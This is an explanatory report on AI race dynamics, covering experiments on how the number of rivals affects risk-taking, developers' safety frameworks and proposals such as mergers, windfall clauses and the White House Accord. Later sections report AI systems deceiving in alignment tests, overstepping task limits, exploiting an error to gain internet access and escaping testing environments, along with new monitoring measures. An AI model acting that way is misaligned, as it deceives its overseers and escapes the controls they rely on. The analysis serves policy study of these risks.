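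The points for each round also changed with the size of the group. If everyone chose Safe, each player earned 1 point a round in a pair, a third of a point in a group of three and nothing in a group of four, and lost 0.2 points in a group of five. The instructions were also longer when there were more players. Pham and colleagues therefore don't treat the differences between groups as an effect of group size.

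The instructions affected the models' choices far more than the number of players did. In the larger races, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 3 percent of the time when the prompt described its company's executive as very cautious, and 99 percent of the time when the executive was very risk-tolerant. The risk of a setback had little effect. In groups of three, the model chose Unsafe 84 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and 82 percent when it was 90 percent.

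A model can also make legal moves without being able to follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model from Alibaba. The model correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules and every question about the points for a single round. But it correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time, how a move would change that state 22 percent, and a player's expected payoff 17 percent.

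Qwen2.5-7B's errors show that a model's choices may not reflect an understanding of the risks. Retelling the same game as a different story raised Qwen's rate of Unsafe choices from zero to as much as about 33 percent. Qwen didn't play in the larger races, however, so its errors don't show that the OpenAI models were equally confused.

Models also differed widely in the two-player races. In the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22 percent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83 percent, compared with 56 percent for the people in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. People also varied more from one another than most of the models did from race to race, so a group of identical models is a poor substitute for a group of different contestants.

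### Why these races can't settle the dispute

In both race studies, a setback hurts only the winner who took the risk. Players lose nothing when a rival has a setback, and a player who loses the race keeps its points no matter how much risk it took. The risk a player adds therefore matters to it only if it wins or ties, as with winner-only risk in the 2013 model.

Under these rules, adding players makes Safe less attractive. Suppose everyone chooses Safe for nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90 percent. They tie, so each gets 50 points of the prize in a pair but only 20 in a group of five. A player who instead chose Unsafe once would win outright but face a 10 percent chance of a setback. That player would get an expected 90 points of the prize, which is 40 more than from tying in a pair and 70 more than from tying in a group of five.

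So even if people clearly chose Unsafe more often in larger groups, that wouldn't contradict Polborn's result, which holds only if losers can still suffer from their own recklessness.

### When greed destroys a common resource

Experiments on shared resources do include a common disaster. In *Collective risk-taking in the commons*, Bochet, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues (2019) put 216 people in groups of three and let each person ask for part of a resource. The resource was worth either 18 or 24, and players knew the probability of each value but not the actual one. If a group's requests added up to more than the resource was worth, everyone in the group got nothing.

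A cautious group asks for 18 in total, usually 6 each, and is certain to get it. A dangerous group asks for 24, usually 8 each, and gets it only if the resource is large. The table shows how often groups reached each outcome, in percent.

| Chance that the resource is large | Cautious outcome | Dangerous outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 65 | 5 |
| 50 | 38 | 12 |
| 70 | 10 | 18 |
| 90 | 1 | 58 |
| 99 | 0 | 79 |

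When the chance was 70 percent, asking for 8 each would have earned players 5.6 on average, less than the 6 they could have had for certain. The dangerous outcome was still almost twice as common as the cautious one, and about 72 percent of groups reached neither. Players' risk aversion didn't predict which they chose.

All the groups had three members, so the results for larger groups are theoretical. *Collective Dangerous Behavior* (2013), an earlier version of the work by Bochet and his co-authors, shows that with enough players a dangerous equilibrium always exists, however unlikely the resource is to be large and however much the players dislike risk. With a resource of 18 or 24, five or more players are enough.

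The cautious equilibrium also becomes harder to sustain. In a cautious group of n players, each gets 18/n. A player who asks for 6 more gets 18/n + 6, but only if the resource is large. For players who care only about their average earnings, caution is an equilibrium only if the chance of a large resource is at most 3/(3 + n). That limit is 60 percent for two players, 50 percent for three and 23 percent for ten.

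Players in larger groups are more tempted here because each has a smaller share to lose, while the extra 6 stays the same. In Polborn's model, adding players mainly shrinks the benefit of taking a risk. An experiment that found more destruction in larger groups would therefore be good evidence about fisheries, where more users mean a smaller catch for each, but not about a disaster in which each contestant loses its life no matter how many others die.

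Some research on common resources also examines what happens when people don't know how many others are using them. Brookins and Watts (2025), in *Group Size and Threshold Uncertainty in Common-Pool Resource Dilemmas*, analyse a game like Bochet's in which both the number of players and the size of the resource are random. *Threshold and Group Size Uncertainty in Common-pool Resources* reports an experiment in which reducing uncertainty about the number of users generally raised expected earnings, but removing it completely lowered them. So telling developers exactly how many rivals they have might not make them more careful, though uncertainty about the number of users is different from a change in the number itself.

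### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varies only the number of rivals in a game that has both a prize for the winner and a disaster that everyone shares. Lim and colleagues' contests had no disaster, and Weber's coordination game, described earlier, had no prize for the winner.

A simple experiment could give each player £10 and let the group compete for another £10 in a lottery. Players can take as many free tickets as they like, but each ticket that counts towards the danger lowers the chance of avoiding disaster by 1 percent. A disaster wipes out the prize and everyone's £10. In one version every ticket counts towards the danger, and in the other only the winner's tickets do. The prize, the £10 and the danger of each ticket stay the same for every group size.

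The models make opposite predictions for the two versions. The table gives the equilibrium for players who care only about their average earnings.

| Players | Tickets each, all count | Total risk (percent) | Tickets each, only winner's count | Total risk (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 28 | 25 | 22 |
| 3 | 17 | 39 | 33 | 28 |
| 5 | 13 | 49 | 40 | 33 |
| 10 | 8 | 56 | 45 | 36 |

If people took fewer tickets in larger groups only when everyone's tickets counted, that would support the explanation for why Polborn and the 2013 model disagree. If they took about the same number in every group, as Lim and colleagues' results suggest they might, dilution would do little to restrain people. People might take more care, though, if the disaster cost them more than £10.

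Some groups should also begin as pairs and gain players between rounds. Comparing them with groups that had the same number of players from the start would show whether people respond more when they see a rival arrive.

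## How have AI developers reacted to new rivals?

Leading AI companies have responded to new rivals by changing their products and their written safety rules. The evidence that new rivals made them test less is weaker, because testing times were already falling before the best-known newcomer arrived. In 2026, when it had more competitors than in 2023, OpenAI twice paused training and shelved a model over safety problems.

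### How many developers are at the frontier?

*Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI system that matches or exceeds the most capable models in use. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, no other public model equaled it, and Google and Anthropic took about a year to match it. By this definition, the number of companies at the frontier grew from one in 2023 to two or three in late 2026.

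Counts that use looser criteria have grown more. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) treats OpenAI and Anthropic as the leaders and names Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (the successor to Elon Musk's xAI) as the companies trailing them, for a total of five. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, whose best models are some months behind, bring the total to at least eight.

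AI laws set thresholds by the computing power used in training. According to Rijo, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California and New York. GPT-4 was probably the first model above the European threshold, and the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 such models by mid-2025. But a fixed threshold is a poor measure of how many companies are competing for the lead, because as computing gets cheaper, more companies cross it, including some that are far behind.

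The race models depend on how likely each rival is to win. Under Gan's contest rule, a company six months behind the leader has 64 percent of the leader's weight. If two companies were tied for the lead and three were six months behind, each leader would have a 26 percent chance of winning, about the same as in a race among four equal companies.

### DeepSeek's R1

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering, and let anyone download it. Benaich (2026) judged in *The State of AI Report 2026* that R1 surpassed OpenAI's o1. A week later, the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that his company would "pull up some releases".

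R1 doesn't seem to have changed the release date of OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3-mini, or cut its testing short. OpenAI released o3-mini on January 31, 11 days after R1, but Altman had already announced on January 17 that the model was final and would be out in a couple of weeks. He had also thanked the outside safety researchers who tested it.

OpenAI did change how it offered its models. It gave free users a reasoning model for the first time, and in February it began to show more of o3-mini's reasoning, as DeepSeek already did with R1. These changes made OpenAI's product more competitive without speeding up its research or shortening its testing.

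Spending rose too, but much of the increase was already planned. Microsoft had announced on January 3 that it would spend $80 billion on data centres that fiscal year. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, the day after R1 appeared, too soon for it to be a response. Meta said on January 24 that it would invest $60 to $65 billion in 2025, and Google's parent company announced $75 billion on February 4. Both had time to adjust their plans after R1 appeared, but there is no evidence of what they would have spent without it. R1's low reported training cost had led some investors to expect less spending on chips, but these companies did not cut back.

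OpenAI's testing time began to fall before DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it. In 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into a week. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine new models, and that people familiar with the testing blamed competitive pressure. Competition from Google, Anthropic and others may have contributed to the fall.

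In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the company's rules for managing severe risks, OpenAI gave another reason for changing how it tests. It wrote that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often and with less training, so it wanted automated tests that could keep up with frequent releases, backed by occasional deeper examinations.

A company can test each release for less time and still take as much precaution. If it goes from two releases a year, each tested for three months, to six releases, each tested for one month, it still does six months of testing a year. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, a month may be enough. But some dangers take a long time to find however small the update is, and shorter tests are more likely to miss them.

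### Grok 4 and a rival without a safety report

xAI's arrival at the frontier is a better test of precaution. In July 2025, the company released Grok 4 without publishing a safety report. The model led several public rankings. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission, and xAI published a report in August.

OpenAI added safeguards that summer, even though a careless rival might have led established companies to relax their rules. Eight days after Grok 4 appeared, it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer. This was the first system OpenAI treated as highly capable in biology, and the company added the corresponding safeguards as a precaution, without definite evidence that the system could help a beginner cause severe harm. Anthropic had taken a similar step in May with Claude Opus 4.

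Both companies had been preparing these safeguards for months, so Grok 4 can't have been the reason for them. But OpenAI still used them after Grok 4 was released. The speed of releases is even weaker evidence of how developers react to rivals. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, but Altman had been promising it since February.

### Rules that depend on what rivals do

Developers' written rules are more direct evidence that rivals can affect precaution. In April 2025, OpenAI added a rule to its framework for cases where another developer builds or releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires.

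OpenAI may do so only if the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

The effect of this rule depends on how the risks combine. Suppose a rival's system has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, while OpenAI's has a 1 percent chance with its usual safeguards and a 3 percent chance with weaker ones. Under weakest-link risk, weaker safeguards leave the total at 10 percent. If the risks are independent, weaker safeguards raise the total from 10.9 to 12.7 percent. OpenAI would still be more protective than its rival, but it would have to decide whether an extra 1.8 percentage points was a meaningful increase.

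Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this provision. A less conspicuous part of the framework requires OpenAI's internal safety group to consider, among other factors, the existing risk from other companies' systems when deciding whether a system's safeguards are sufficient. A careless rival can therefore influence an ordinary release decision, even if OpenAI never uses the special provision.

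The provision was still part of OpenAI's rules in September 2026. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI applied the framework to a new model, Astra, and linked to the April 2025 version. By then it was planning a revision. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI considered its original framework, written largely in 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own.

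Anthropic had a similar provision earlier, in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company said it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because it would then be adding little to the risk. If it did, it would also have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

The policy changed much more in February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) published version 3.0. The company had promised to stop training more capable models if it couldn't make them safe. Semafor reported that it replaced this promise with more flexible responses. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

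The policy, in a passage quoted by PC Gamer, says that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The concern is that a careful company would lose its influence over the others. This argument doesn't require many rivals, because one capable and careless company would be enough.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguards already in place. Some stricter measures, including a high standard of protection against theft, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic promised to match a competitor's safeguards if they were more effective and it could adopt them at a similar cost. Time reported that Anthropic had also promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.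 The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

Critics doubt that the remaining promises will hold. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. Even if Anthropic's safeguards stay the same, rivals may be less willing to slow down if they no longer trust Anthropic to do the same.

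In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind also said that its adoption of the protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It presented some measures as recommendations to the industry because they would do little good if only a few companies followed them. Its later changes concerned what systems can do rather than how rivals behave. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its definitions of the most dangerous capabilities, and in April 2026 the company added a new category of capability to track.

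More rivals make both kinds of rule more likely to apply. If each rival had a 10 percent chance of releasing a dangerous system without proper safeguards, the chance that at least one did so would be 19 percent with two rivals and 34 percent with four. But more rivals also make it more likely that one of them has a better safeguard that Anthropic has promised to match. This effect is weaker if good safeguards are expensive, because the promise covers only those with a similar cost.

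### Holding back in 2026

OpenAI's conduct in the second half of 2026 is the best evidence that developers can take precautions even in a crowded race. In July, OpenAI learned from an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, that isolated computing environments alone couldn't contain its most capable systems. In August, it said it couldn't rule out that its Astra model had critical hacking abilities, meaning the model could attack well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

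Later that month, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and had put its largest planned run on hold. Its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the systems it monitored. OpenAI attributed these changes to the Hugging Face incident and the growing abilities of its models, not to anything its rivals had done.

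OpenAI still released models quickly. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, and two more GPT-6 models followed within weeks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). An improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October, but on September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, GPT-6.1 Astra had been more likely than earlier models to deceive and to overstep the limits of its tasks.

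The decision was a competitive setback. Jackson notes it came a day before OpenAI's annual event for software developers, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. He also warns that Anthropic might take advantage of the delay and that the trailing companies had strong incentives to release their own models despite safety concerns.

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model exploited an error to gain limited internet access. In a November statement, the company said that demanding stronger evidence of safety slows its releases but gives it more confidence to proceed, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

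The delay was short, however. OpenAI kept the underlying model and released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In Gan's model, one of three evenly matched companies loses 2.75 percent of its expected payoff if it delays by a month. A company might accept such a loss several times but still be unwilling to fall a year behind.

OpenAI may also have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra to protect itself from ordinary business losses. A deceptive product could drive away customers, and California sued the company in November over at least 80 incidents in which its AI agents escaped their testing environments. As in Choi and colleagues' model, a company has a reason to wait when it would pay for a failure itself. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of how OpenAI would act if a disaster would harm everyone and waiting would not protect the company.

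### Why the effect of more rivals is hard to isolate

New rivals arrived while much else was changing, including how capable the models were. More capable models give developers more reason to be careful, because they can do more harm, but they also make winning more valuable. If precaution rises, more capable models may be raising it while additional rivals lower it.

The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic also grew quickly, from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). A larger business raises a company's survival stake, B, but fast growth also suggests a larger prize, V. Revenue figures alone therefore don't show whether V/B, and with it the incentive to take risks, has risen.

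Governments were also intervening. OpenAI wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to meet new European and Californian laws. Tech Brew reported that the US government was pressing companies to submit new models for review, and that Anthropic had withdrawn two models after an order to cut off foreign users. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before it signed the White House Accord.

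These pressures affected several companies at once. In August 2026, Siegler wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that frontier development seemed almost paused, although the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. They might have been following one another, responding to the same dangers, or preparing for the same government reviews. The timing alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

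Entry also isn't random. Companies join when the prize looks large or the technology becomes easier to copy, and either could make existing companies hurry even without a new rival. A surprise entry avoids some of this problem, but DeepSeek's R1 was only partly a surprise, because the company had shown an early version in November 2024.

### Records that would help

The most useful record would cover every model that a developer seriously considered releasing, including those it shelved. For each model, it would give the dates when training ended, when outside testers gained access and when the company decided whether to release it, along with the hours spent on testing and any changes that followed. A list of releases alone would omit GPT-6.1 Astra, one of the clearest cases of precaution.

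Researchers could then examine how testing varies with the developer's lead over its nearest rival and with the number of other companies close behind. They should measure the two separately, because only the lead matters in the 2013 model with public capabilities, while the number of rivals matters in Polborn's model even when all of them are level. Comparing releases by the same company would also remove some of the differences in culture and wealth between developers, though researchers would still have to account for how much more capable each AI model was than the last.

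Planned release dates would also help, if companies gave them to a regulator or independent auditor before a rival's announcement. Altman's message about o3-mini is useful because it shows the release date OpenAI had planned before R1 appeared. A few dozen such records, and the testing planned for each model, could show whether companies respond to a new rival by releasing sooner, testing less, or both.

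## Would fewer AI developers mean less risk?

Most models of AI races imply that fewer developers would be better, but they differ on how far mergers would have to go to reduce risk. The table gives total risk, in percent, with four developers, two and one. It uses values from earlier examples, and some of the figures are new calculations.

| Model | Four | Two | One |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, capabilities unknown (e = 1, μ = 1) | 75 | 50 | 0 |
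| Polborn, best equilibrium (m = 30, V/B = 0.1) | 39 | 42 | 0 |
| Small example based on Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 10 units split among all | 26 | 22 | 14 |
| Gan, danger fixed per company | 83 | 56 | 4 |

A lone developer would win the prize however carefully it worked, so it has little reason to take risks. In the last two rows it takes some risk anyway, because it loses something by waiting.

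### Merging developers

Armstrong and colleagues recommended mergers because of the pattern in the first row. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can sometimes improve welfare. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that governments could limit the number of competitors and support those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities. The support depends on the limit because, in their model, extra resources make AGI safer only when there are few firms.

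In Polborn's model, merging four developers into two does slight harm because it undoes some of the dilution that made them careful. Merging the last two, however, ends the race.

The harm from stopping at two developers is only 3 percentage points, and that estimate depends on four developers reaching their best equilibrium as reliably as two would. Coordination experiments suggest they wouldn't. If four developers were even slightly more likely than two to end up at maximum recklessness, the merger could make the race safer.

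It also matters which developers merge. Suppose four teams know one another's capabilities in the 2013 model, with e = 1 and μ = 1. Total risk averages 80 percent. If the leader merges with the second team and keeps its own capability, its closest rival becomes the third team. Its average lead doubles, and total risk falls to 60 percent. If the two weakest teams merge and the merged team is no stronger than the better of them, neither the lead nor the risk changes. A merger of the second and third teams could even raise the risk, if pooling their staff and chips brought them closer to the leader.

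When each development programme adds its own risk to the total, a merger reduces risk most if the merged company closes one of its programmes. Two teams that keep building separate systems under one owner are still two sources of danger, although the owner has no reason to make them race each other.

### One project for the West, or for the world

Some people want to go further and combine all Western work on AGI in one project, much as the Manhattan Project did for the atomic bomb. If three Western developers joined forces and a Chinese project stayed outside, the number of contestants would fall from four to two. That would lower the risk from 75 percent to 50 in the first model in the table, but raise it from 39 percent to 42 in Polborn's. An international project that included China would leave one contestant, which is the safest number in every row.

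These comparisons assume that the remaining rivals are no more hostile than before. In the 2013 model without information, total risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity, e. When μ is 1, total risk is 38 percent for four companies with an enmity of 0.4 and 44 percent for two states with an enmity of 0.9. Replacing several companies with two governments could therefore make the race more dangerous if each government considered the other's victory almost as bad as a disaster.

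Hadshar and Davidson (2024) argue in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* that a single project might reduce racing within the West and could be easier to protect from theft because there would be fewer places to attack. Its effect on the race with China is uncertain. If the project sped up American development, the United States might get so far ahead that both sides raced less, but China might also speed up in response. Bureaucracy could instead slow the project down.

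Forethought, the research organisation that published the analysis, found it very unclear whether centralising AI development would be good or bad overall. It tentatively guessed that centralising would be bad because it would concentrate power. It recommended work on making either arrangement go well over work on making a single project more likely.

The models in the table can't account for this objection because they measure only the chance of disaster. A safe victory counts as a success even if the winning project then dominates everyone else. People who thought living under that domination would be nearly as bad as a disaster would need a large reduction in risk to accept a single project.

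An international project would share control among governments, which might ease this concern, and it would leave fewer rivals outside. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note, sets out the advantages and drawbacks and describes a preferred version. The author tentatively thinks such a project is feasible and desirable. The project is meant to end the rivalry between states, but those states would have to agree to it.

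### Limits on computing power

Governments could also limit each developer's chips without changing the number of developers. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, such a limit has the opposite effects to the extra resources described earlier. It always delays AGI, but it makes AGI safer only when there are more firms than the critical number. When there are fewer, firms expect to gain from AGI, so a longer wait leads them to favour speed over safety.

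In the small example based on the model, the critical number of developers is 2 + V/B, where V is the value of the prize and B is the survival stake. With five developers, a limit would lower the risk only if the prize were worth less than three times the survival stake. A government would have to estimate this ratio to know whether a limit would raise or lower the risk.

The delay from limiting firms' resources may matter more than the change in risk. In the example, cutting each firm's resources from 10 units to 1 changes the risk by less than 3 percentage points, but it lengthens the average wait for AGI from 1.4 years to 15 with five firms, and from 5 years to 42 with two. If researchers used the extra time to learn how to build AGI safely, the limit could reduce the risk even with two firms. The example leaves this out because each firm's risk depends only on how it divides its own resources.

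Companies could respond differently to a cut in computing power if they could take some from their customers. In Gan's model, three companies put half their computing power into research and 45 percent into serving customers. A new calculation from his equations shows that a cut of up to 47 percent wouldn't slow them, because they would put a larger share of what remained into research. Total risk would stay at 75 percent. A cut of 74 percent would be too large to offset this way, and total risk would fall to 66 percent. Both risk figures assume that safety research works as well with fewer chips. If it didn't, a moderate cut would make the race more dangerous.

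### Sharing the prize

A windfall clause is a promise by AI companies to give away a large part of any enormous profits they earn from AI. O'Keefe and others proposed it in 2020, mainly to spread the benefits of AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added it to the 2013 race model and found that it could also make the race safer.

The clause works by reducing the difference between winning and losing. Suppose a company would get 1 from winning safely and nothing if a rival won. All the companies promise to give 60 percent of the prize to causes they partly care about, and each values a dollar given to those causes two thirds as much as a dollar it keeps. The winner now gets 0.4 from what it keeps and 0.4 from the donation, or 0.8 in total. Each loser gets 0.4 from the same donation, which is half of what the winner gets, instead of nothing.

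In general, if the winner gives away a share t and companies value each donated dollar at 1 − d, they behave as if their enmity were

e(1 − t)/(1 − td).

Here t is 0.6 and d is a third, so enmity falls from 1 to 0.5. The next table uses these values with μ = 1. The first two columns of results cover companies that know one another's capabilities. The last column shows the pledge that would bring total risk to zero if nobody knew any capabilities. All figures are percentages.

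| Companies | Total risk, no clause | Total risk, 60 percent pledge | Pledge needed for zero risk, capabilities unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67 | 42 | 60 |
| 3 | 75 | 53 | 75 |
| 5 | 83 | 67 | 86 |
| 10 | 91 | 82 | 93 |

The same pledge achieves less when more companies compete. It reduces the value of getting ahead by the same proportion however many there are, but more companies usually mean a smaller lead.

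Companies still have a strong reason to sign when they have many rivals, because the race without a clause is so dangerous. With these values, signing roughly doubles each company's expected payoff when there are two companies and raises it almost ninefold when there are ten. Bova and colleagues similarly find that companies more often benefit from joining when the race is more dangerous.

Bova and colleagues also address two objections. The first is that a company might refuse to sign and still benefit from the safer race that the others create. To prevent this, the clause could take effect only after every company has joined, but then each additional company is one more that could block it. The second is that a winner with very powerful AI might break its promise and be strong enough to obstruct the courts. Bova and colleagues reply that companies have a lot to gain from making the promise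 credible, but this doesn't show that there is a way to do so. Their finding that companies rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead doesn't answer the objection either, because it applies only before anyone has won.

A smaller prize makes contestants more careful in both Polborn's model and Gan's, so this proposal depends less than mergers do on which model is right. In one of Gan's checks with three companies, cutting the prize from half to a quarter of everything they have at stake lowers total risk from 75 to 49 percent. The companies would reach that level if the winner had to divide half its prize equally among all three.

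### Publishing every finding at once

Gan examines a way to remove the contest without changing the prize or the number of companies. If every company published its capability findings immediately, they would all work from the same technology and reach each new level together.

Suppose one of three companies does enough extra research to reach the end of the period a month early. If it keeps its findings private, only that company arrives early, which improves its chance of winning and adds only a third of the danger that a joint speed-up would add. If it publishes, all three arrive a month early, so it faces the full danger of the faster pace. Its chance of winning doesn't change, and it gains only a month's less waiting.

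Each company therefore weighs the same benefit and danger as an industry that chose its pace jointly. In Gan's scenario, average research falls from 50 percent of computing power to 0.06 percent, and total risk falls from 75 percent to 6 percent. In the version where companies divide the danger, the number of companies doesn't change this result.

Real publication would fall short of this, as Gan acknowledges. Companies that published after a delay could still get ahead. Under his contest rule, a company six months ahead of two tied rivals would win 44 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three were tied. Companies could also keep their best research private, which would give them a reason to speed up again.

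Foreign rivals are a harder problem because they could read the published findings without sharing their own. Gan leaves these rivals out of the model. Limiting publication to domestic companies would require some way to keep the findings from leaking abroad.

Publication could also create new contestants, because a group that couldn't have built a dangerous system by itself might do so with the leaders' methods. Under added-up risk, each such group would be another source of danger, and the incentives among the original companies wouldn't restrain it. Publishing findings about safety avoids much of this problem, but it doesn't end the contest.

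### The White House Accord and a common rule on speed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence leaves companies' findings private and concentrates on how they check their own models. President Trump and the heads of six companies signed it on September 29, 2026. According to the text reported in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company that trains and deploys frontier models promises four layers of controls and audits:

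- Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
- An internal team to make sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work.
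- An independent committee of the company's board to oversee the results and make sure that problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves.

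Amodei, one of the signatories, called the agreement only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that reducing the risks required legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in race dynamics (quoted in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

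Gan's model supports the last part of that criticism. A company that hires auditors and reports to its board still gains just as much from getting a month ahead, so the accord doesn't slow the race. Turning its four layers into law wouldn't slow it either, because each company would still choose its own speed.

The accord could still lower the risk by making companies' safety work more effective, though companies would offset part of the benefit by racing faster. If safety research became 25 percent more productive, total risk at the original pace would fall from 75 to 63 percent. In Gan's model, companies would respond by racing faster, raising research from 50 to 61 percent of their computing power, and total risk would end up at 66 percent.

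The prediction about speed leaves out the time it takes to fix problems that audits find, because Gan doesn't model the audits. If outside auditors found serious flaws in every company's next model, all the companies might have to wait. The accord would then slow the race even without a speed limit. This would depend on the companies treating the findings as a reason to stop, which the accord leaves to their judgement. A company that found few problems would also gain an advantage over one that looked harder.

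A common rule would instead set the same limit on research for everyone. In Gan's scenario, the rule that the three companies would choose together lowers total risk as much as publishing everything at once, and it lengthens the period from 18 months to 69. If the companies would accept a delay of at most 12 months, the best rule still leaves total risk at 47 percent. If racing at full speed carried a risk of 25 percent instead of 75, the companies' preferred rule would cut it to 3.8 percent.

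Such a rule would make the number of companies much less important. If the companies divided a fixed danger among themselves, they would jointly choose the same pace whether there were two of them or ten, but if each added a danger of its own, they would choose a slower pace as more joined. They would not speed up to beat an extra rival in either case, provided the rule bound that rival too.

Companies might welcome a rule of this kind. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that calls for industry-wide regulation may be partly self-interested, because common limits relieve firms of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. But each company would still gain by secretly breaking the rule, and checking compliance becomes harder as the number of companies grows.

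Competition law is another obstacle, since it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back. Gan cites a law firm's view that the regular meetings planned under the accord may already raise antitrust concerns. He suggests that the law could treat agreements on safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. US guidance already allows some joint ventures and standards to be judged case by case, but Gan doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

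His estimates also count only what the companies have at stake. A slower pace would delay medicines and other benefits for the public, which might favour a looser rule, but a catastrophe would do far more harm to the public than to the companies, which favours a stricter one. A rule that bound only the accord's six signatories would leave out Chinese developers, since all six are US companies, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*.
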